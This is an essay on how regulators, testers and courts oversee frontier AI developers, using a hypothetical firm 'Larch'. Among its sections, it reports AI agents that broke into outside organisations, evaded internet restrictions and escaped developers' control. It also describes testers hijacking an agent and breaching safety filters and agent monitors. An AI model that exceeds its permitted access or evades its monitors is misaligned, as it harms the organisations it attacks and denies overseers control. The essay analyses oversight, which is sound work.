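AI also changes faster than planes or reactors. The MAX was a version of a plane from the 1960s, and a resident inspector can spend years learning one reactor. Larch might replace its model within months. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed sixteen months after regulators first warned it about its liquidity, and a regulator that took as long over Larch's filter might finish after Larch had retired the model.

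Officials in the older industries also had settled standards. Supervisors could compare Silicon Valley Bank's cash with a 30-day requirement, even though they didn't enforce it. Aviation software must meet detailed documentation rules that let an outsider trace each requirement to a test. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to keep similar records, which would help both regulators and courts. But the records would only show how Larch had tested the filter, not whether 4 failures in 100 was acceptable.

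The older industries learned much of what they know from accidents. Investigators examine every airliner crash, and nuclear operators circulate reports of small faults so others can check for them. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks seem less clear. INPO's reviewers could tell a plant what had gone wrong elsewhere, but officials reviewing Larch's release plan would often have to judge failures nobody had seen yet. Larch's rivals might know of some near misses, but because they compete for the same customers, they have less reason to share them than the nuclear operators had.

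## What have governments obtained by consulting frontier developers?

Governments have mostly obtained information and fixes. Official testers found faults that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and outsiders now see more of what happens inside some of these companies. There is much less evidence that voluntary contact has made a developer delay or cancel a release. When developers' AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026, the EU's AI Office judged the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more.

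| Arrangement in December 2026 | What the developer provides | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, safety reports and answers to formal requests | The Commission can fine it and restrict its model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models and safeguards for testing | No legal penalty |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Access to models for testing | No penalty under the agreement |
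| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board review | No legal penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Access to internal systems and staff | METR can say in public that Anthropic limited its access |

### The EU's year of talking

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Its AI Office, which oversees these models, spent that year talking with the companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, described the supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

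Under the EU's code of practice, a developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each of its most advanced models by the time it releases that model. The report describes the risks the developer considered, its test results and its safeguards. Larch would have to explain why it thought a filter that failed in 4 out of 100 attempts was good enough.

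Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Refusing carries no penalty, but Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties.

### Requests backed by fines

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from these developers, test their models, order corrections and issue fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Larch had an annual turnover of €50 billion, it could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

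The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). One technology executive thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (quoted in Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. Officials had tried persuasion first, then sent formal requests to the companies that ignored it, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

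Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. Each includes a deadline and a warning that the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. This is closer to inspection than consultation, although the same officials and companies were talking informally a few weeks earlier.

The requests also covered the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. So a year of cooperative contact had not given officials the information they wanted about its most serious incidents. The companies' answers aren't public, so it is too early to say whether the threat of a fine produced better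 information.

The effect of that threat depends on whether companies expect the Commission to carry it out. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, as saying that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

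The AI Office has also tried to depend less on what developers choose to tell it. Employees and contractors can now report problems anonymously through a secure inbox, and officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. If Larch left an awkward test out of its report, one of its testers could tell the AI Office. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain about its developer. But Help Net Security notes that the complaints tool for the public doesn't cover model developers' duties.

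### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments have relied on developers' agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers said they would let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given British testers that access.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Neither institute had the power to stop a release.

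The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the whole budget would pay for ten.

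CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of some AI systems.

According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House has also asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

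On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't publish the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests cover models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, CBS News reported that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

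Officials may have good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, since a developer could train its model on the exact questions. But if they also hide the standard, outsiders can't tell whether a developer met it or whether officials treated developers alike.

### What official testing has changed

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security weaknesses. The testers combined these with a way of misleading the agent to take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

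British testers focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them access that ordinary users don't have, including versions of its models without some safeguards. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed parts of its system in response.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had given both institutes early versions of the filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. After the testers found a way past the filters that worked on many different requests, Anthropic redesigned the system instead of just blocking that method.

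These cases are close to what consultation is supposed to do for Larch. They also show that continuing contact is useful, because testers could try the new version and report again.

However, both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to publicise successful cooperation. The repairs were also in the companies' interest, since neither wanted customers to discover the faults. These cases don't show what would happen if a government test found that the only safe choice was to delay a valuable product.

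Public evidence of that kind is hard to find. The US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for a time, but it used export controls, which are compulsory. There may be other cases, since ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases. But without published criteria or results, outsiders can't tell whether testing was the reason.

### The accord and earlier promises

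The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes beyond testing to cover how companies check themselves. On 3 December officials met the six signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

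The meeting turned a general promise into one people can check, since it should be clear by February whether each company has an auditor. The quality of the auditors may remain unclear because each company hires its own. A company that misses a deadline will not have broken any law.

Earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* on commitments made to the Biden administration, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

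The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so some companies with low scores may protect their models well but say little about it. The 16 also included companies such as Adobe and IBM, which aren't frontier developers. Still, a public promise puts little pressure on a company if the public has no way to check it.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released such a model in May 2025, it had published only part of that definition. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. Both accounts can be true,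 because Anthropic may have complied with the policy in force at the time while doing less than it had first promised.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems so they could check some of Anthropic's claims. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

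Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, but it can't veto findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought much more control over what reviewers could publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

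Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that governments place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank supervisors work for the government and can order a bank to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can ignore its advice, though METR's staff may well learn as much as bank supervisors do. Anthropic also still decides what belongs in the categories it can redact, as the consultant Mark Neely points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026).

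METR's work can help regulators, although it isn't consultation as defined here because METR isn't a regulator. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organization gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and works with the British institute. It takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments, though they give it free use of their models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reports that they found new weaknesses in both systems.

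### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

A separate METR study, which Anthropic had agreed to before the October arrangement, shows what this sort of access can reveal. For about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. It found that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

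In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The numbers are close, but readers of the public report would have got a different impression.

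The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In May, METR had also found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's previous report.

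METR (2026) objected in particular to a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the terms of this study let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

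That concern is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from a government that can protect secrets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report and use a subpoena to get it.

### State reporting and audit laws

Some American states have made disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for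 each violation.

Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois will go further and require an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. An auditor could check whether Larch ran the tests described in its safety framework, which a state official couldn't do by reading the framework on Larch's website.

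### Who heard about the 2026 incidents?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The victim told the public before the developer knew what its agents had done. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. Rules about how closely developers watch their agents might have helped.

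On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of them. The dates don't show when Anthropic first noticed the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed another incident in September.

Bot Mutiny's record of OpenAI's incidents also includes one in which the company's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. Data breach laws help little in such a case because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and that organisation may not know one has occurred.

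It is unclear which of these incidents a developer was legally required to report. Under the EU code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the European market, and the companies were still testing some of these agents.

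California's law has gaps too. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but a break-in that hurts nobody could easily fall outside it. New York's law was not yet in force.

Developers were therefore largely free to decide whom to tell and when. They did eventually disclose a lot. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR's report of 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The report gave far more detail than a short incident form would have, but it came six weeks after the attack and depended on OpenAI's willingness to open its records.

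### The pauses in training

The incidents led both companies to stop some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its controls. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as part of efforts to improve alignment and security.

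OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use software tools. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had enough additional safeguards.

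A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

These concessions were bigger than any that official testing is publicly known to have produced, and the companies presented them as their own decisions. Outside pressure may still have mattered. By the end of August the EU could fine both companies and had begun asking formal questions, and the incidents had exposed them to lawsuits. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these mattered, or whether managers would have stopped anyway after seeing what their agents had done.

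The companies also decided when to start again. OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to restart its largest training run on 28 August, whereas Boeing couldn't return the 737 MAX to service in the United States until the FAA approved its repairs.

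## What have lawsuits changed at AI companies so far?

Lawsuits have won settlements from AI companies and may have sped up new protections for teenagers. But by early December 2026, there was no report of a court ordering a frontier developer to change how it builds or releases its models. Most of the important cases were at an early stage. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the same companies, so it is hard to tell what the lawsuits achieved on their own.

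### Damages after an injury or death

The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued that the app's design was defective and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn families of the danger.

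In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where Garcia objected to the ideas in a conversation. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which other judges are free to reject.

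The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A claim of defective design is stronger if the company had a safer option available.

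Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 California cases, which lets one judge deal with the questions they share, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to the local news site The San Francisco Focal (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). There was still no report of a verdict.

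Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who weren't using the chatbot, like the clinics in Larch's case. The largest group comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and the attacker opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended warning the police and that its public relations side overruled them, which OpenAI denies.

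In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). The plaintiffs include the provincial government and the school district. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear OpenAI's separate request to move the dispute to British Columbia.

Early rulings can sound more important than they are. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit against OpenAI to proceed over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that the judge decided only that a similar case in state court was no reason to stop this one. He didn't decide whether OpenAI could be liable.

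In one case, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order continued an existing suspension.

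The money at stake in these private suits is small for a company of Larch's size. If each of the 33 coordinated cases ended in an award as large as the $28.45 million in the first Boeing verdict, the total would be about $940 million, less than 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion. But more claims could follow, and a trial would also bring bad publicity and make documents public.

### Protections for teenagers

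The companies made several changes after families and states sued. Each time, they were also under pressure from elsewhere.

| Change | Lawsuits by then | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Garcia, and a new case in Texas | Investigation by the Texas attorney general |
| September 2025: OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine | Letters from state attorneys general, questions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate hearing |
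| November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Garcia and several others | FTC questions, a new California law on chatbots, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| August 2026: OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens of private suits, and Florida's | Investigation by 42 attorneys general, Meta's child-safety settlement with most states |

OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It could hardly have planned those improvements in response to a complaint it had just received, but it may have known that a lawsuit or news story was coming.

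OpenAI then introduced parental controls on 29 September. By that date, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to the company about children's safety while reviewing its plan to restructure. OpenAI needed to satisfy them, which gave them more leverage than one family had. But the lawsuits may have contributed to that pressure. Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing that month, and the attorneys general mentioned recent deaths in their letter.

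When Character.AI announced its ban for under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. This is only weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter, because a company fighting a case has little reason to suggest that the plaintiffs were right.

In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal rules for chatbots and a senator opened an investigation, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. It hadn't faced a suit like Raine's, so publicity and political pressure may be enough to produce such a change. But Meta was already defending many lawsuits over social media's effects on children, so the threat of liability may also have contributed.

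A company may also change its rules before a lawsuit is filed, in which case the suit can't explain the change. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In late February 2026, the company told them it had changed its rules for referring dangerous users to the police and would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rules. The families filed their California suits two months later.

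OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to attribute to lawsuits. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month the court coordinated the California cases, but it said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The lawsuits and the low usage each gave OpenAI a reason to drop it.

The clearest change at a frontier developer came from a copyright case. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement required the company to destroy them, so there is little doubt that the lawsuit caused this change. Copyright law also made the threat of damages unusually strong, because the authors could identify the books and the law sets damages for each work without proof of how much its author lost. People harmed by chatbots usually have neither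 advantage.

### Suits by states

State attorneys general are mostly relying on laws against misleading consumers. A state can often win such a case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product. On 28 September it asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had paused training its most capable models,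 but OpenAI had announced that pause a few days before the request.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They claim OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, a wrong that endangers the health or safety of the community. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models share human values.

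Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states' examples of false reassurance include an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Consumer law could therefore give some force to voluntary promises that no regulator can enforce. But Larch could also reduce its risk of such a suit by no longer calling its filter reliable, without improving the filter.

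Nine state courts, including Florida's, are now considering many of the same claims and could rule differently. An order about "human values" would also need a test that a judge could apply, and experts don't agree on one.

California itself sued OpenAI in November, over its agents rather than its advice to users. The state says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its most powerful models. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The company replies that every major AI developer has this problem and that it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

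Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of the attack on Hugging Face. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account private.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best current models. Most of the harm the nonprofits fear hasn't happened yet, so their lawsuit is partly an attempt to regulate the companies before it does.

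The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unfair or break other laws. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of violating California's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

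The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property, which this law requires of any private plaintiff. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). That argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The court would not count time spent preparing the lawsuit.

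Even if the nonprofits can sue, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate. The companies can argue that a court shouldn't go further than California's SB 53, which imposes duties on developers but lets them keep building more capable models. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so a developer outside the case could carry on. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported two months earlier that lawyers doubted this kind of suit. No ruling had been reported by early December.

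### Why victims may still lose

One of OpenAI's defences in the shooting cases is that ChatGPT isn't a product. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company calls it a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product. If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. Conway's approach in Garcia offers a compromise, which treats a missing age check as a product defect but not an opinion the chatbot expresses.

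OpenAI also argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot. The argument is strongest when the plaintiff objects to information that anyone could lawfully publish. It is weaker against a claim that a company ignored its own warnings about a user, because that claim is about the company's conduct.

Social media companies have long had another defence in Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which protects websites from most claims over what other people post. But a chatbot writes its own replies, and TNW (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. Garcia didn't settle the question, because Character Technologies relied on free speech instead.

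Proving causation may be harder. A suicide often has several causes, and a jury has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI said Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family can argue that those messages did little good if the same system also encouraged him.

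In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school, and that use fell to about three messages a day in the months before the attack. The plaintiffs will also have to persuade a jury that calling the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later.

Three suits concern a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The attacker had more than 200 conversations with ChatGPT and asked about guns and when the campus would be busiest, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it couldn't have known the attacker's plans. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November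 OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them.

OpenAI had more warning in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had reviewed the account. But knowing about a danger doesn't always create a duty to warn. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient is likely to attack. One plaintiff wants to extend that rule to OpenAI, which replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

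Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so Larch would keep its main defences against the clinics.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened two inquiries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

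The second is an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, which an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Myrow links the investigation to the Hugging Face attack, while Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Such investigations can take years.

An FTC investigation is closer to inspection than to liability. The agency can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct and seek an order that typically lasts 20 years. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general powers, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the order. An order could matter more to Larch than a single award of damages, because Larch would have to follow it for several generations of models.

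### New liability laws

European law is becoming more favourable to victims on some of these points. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files.

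The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm.

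Even so, the clinics in Larch's case would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim. A patient injured when the clinics shut down could sue, but would have to persuade a court that a filter that failed 4 times in 100 was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Companies can sometimes escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, but Larch's own test results would rule out that defence.

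A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the clinics more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to let courts presume, in some negligence cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National negligence rules, which differ between countries, therefore still decide most claims by businesses.

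US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

On 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability could deter managers even when the harm is too large for the company to pay for, because managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insurers. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, which would be difficult if an agent did something nobody had asked for. Florida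 opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 on the theory that ChatGPT, if it were a person, would be guilty of helping the university attacker.

States are also creating new grounds for private suits. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. The parents of a 13-year-old girl used it when they sued Google in November, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan a suicide, which she didn't attempt (Common Dreams, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).

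Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical information about their models. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 goes further. It would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Under that bill, Larch could publish its 4 per cent failure rate, release the model and owe nothing if its own carelessness helped to cause such a disaster.

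## Can the two be combined without one weakening the other?

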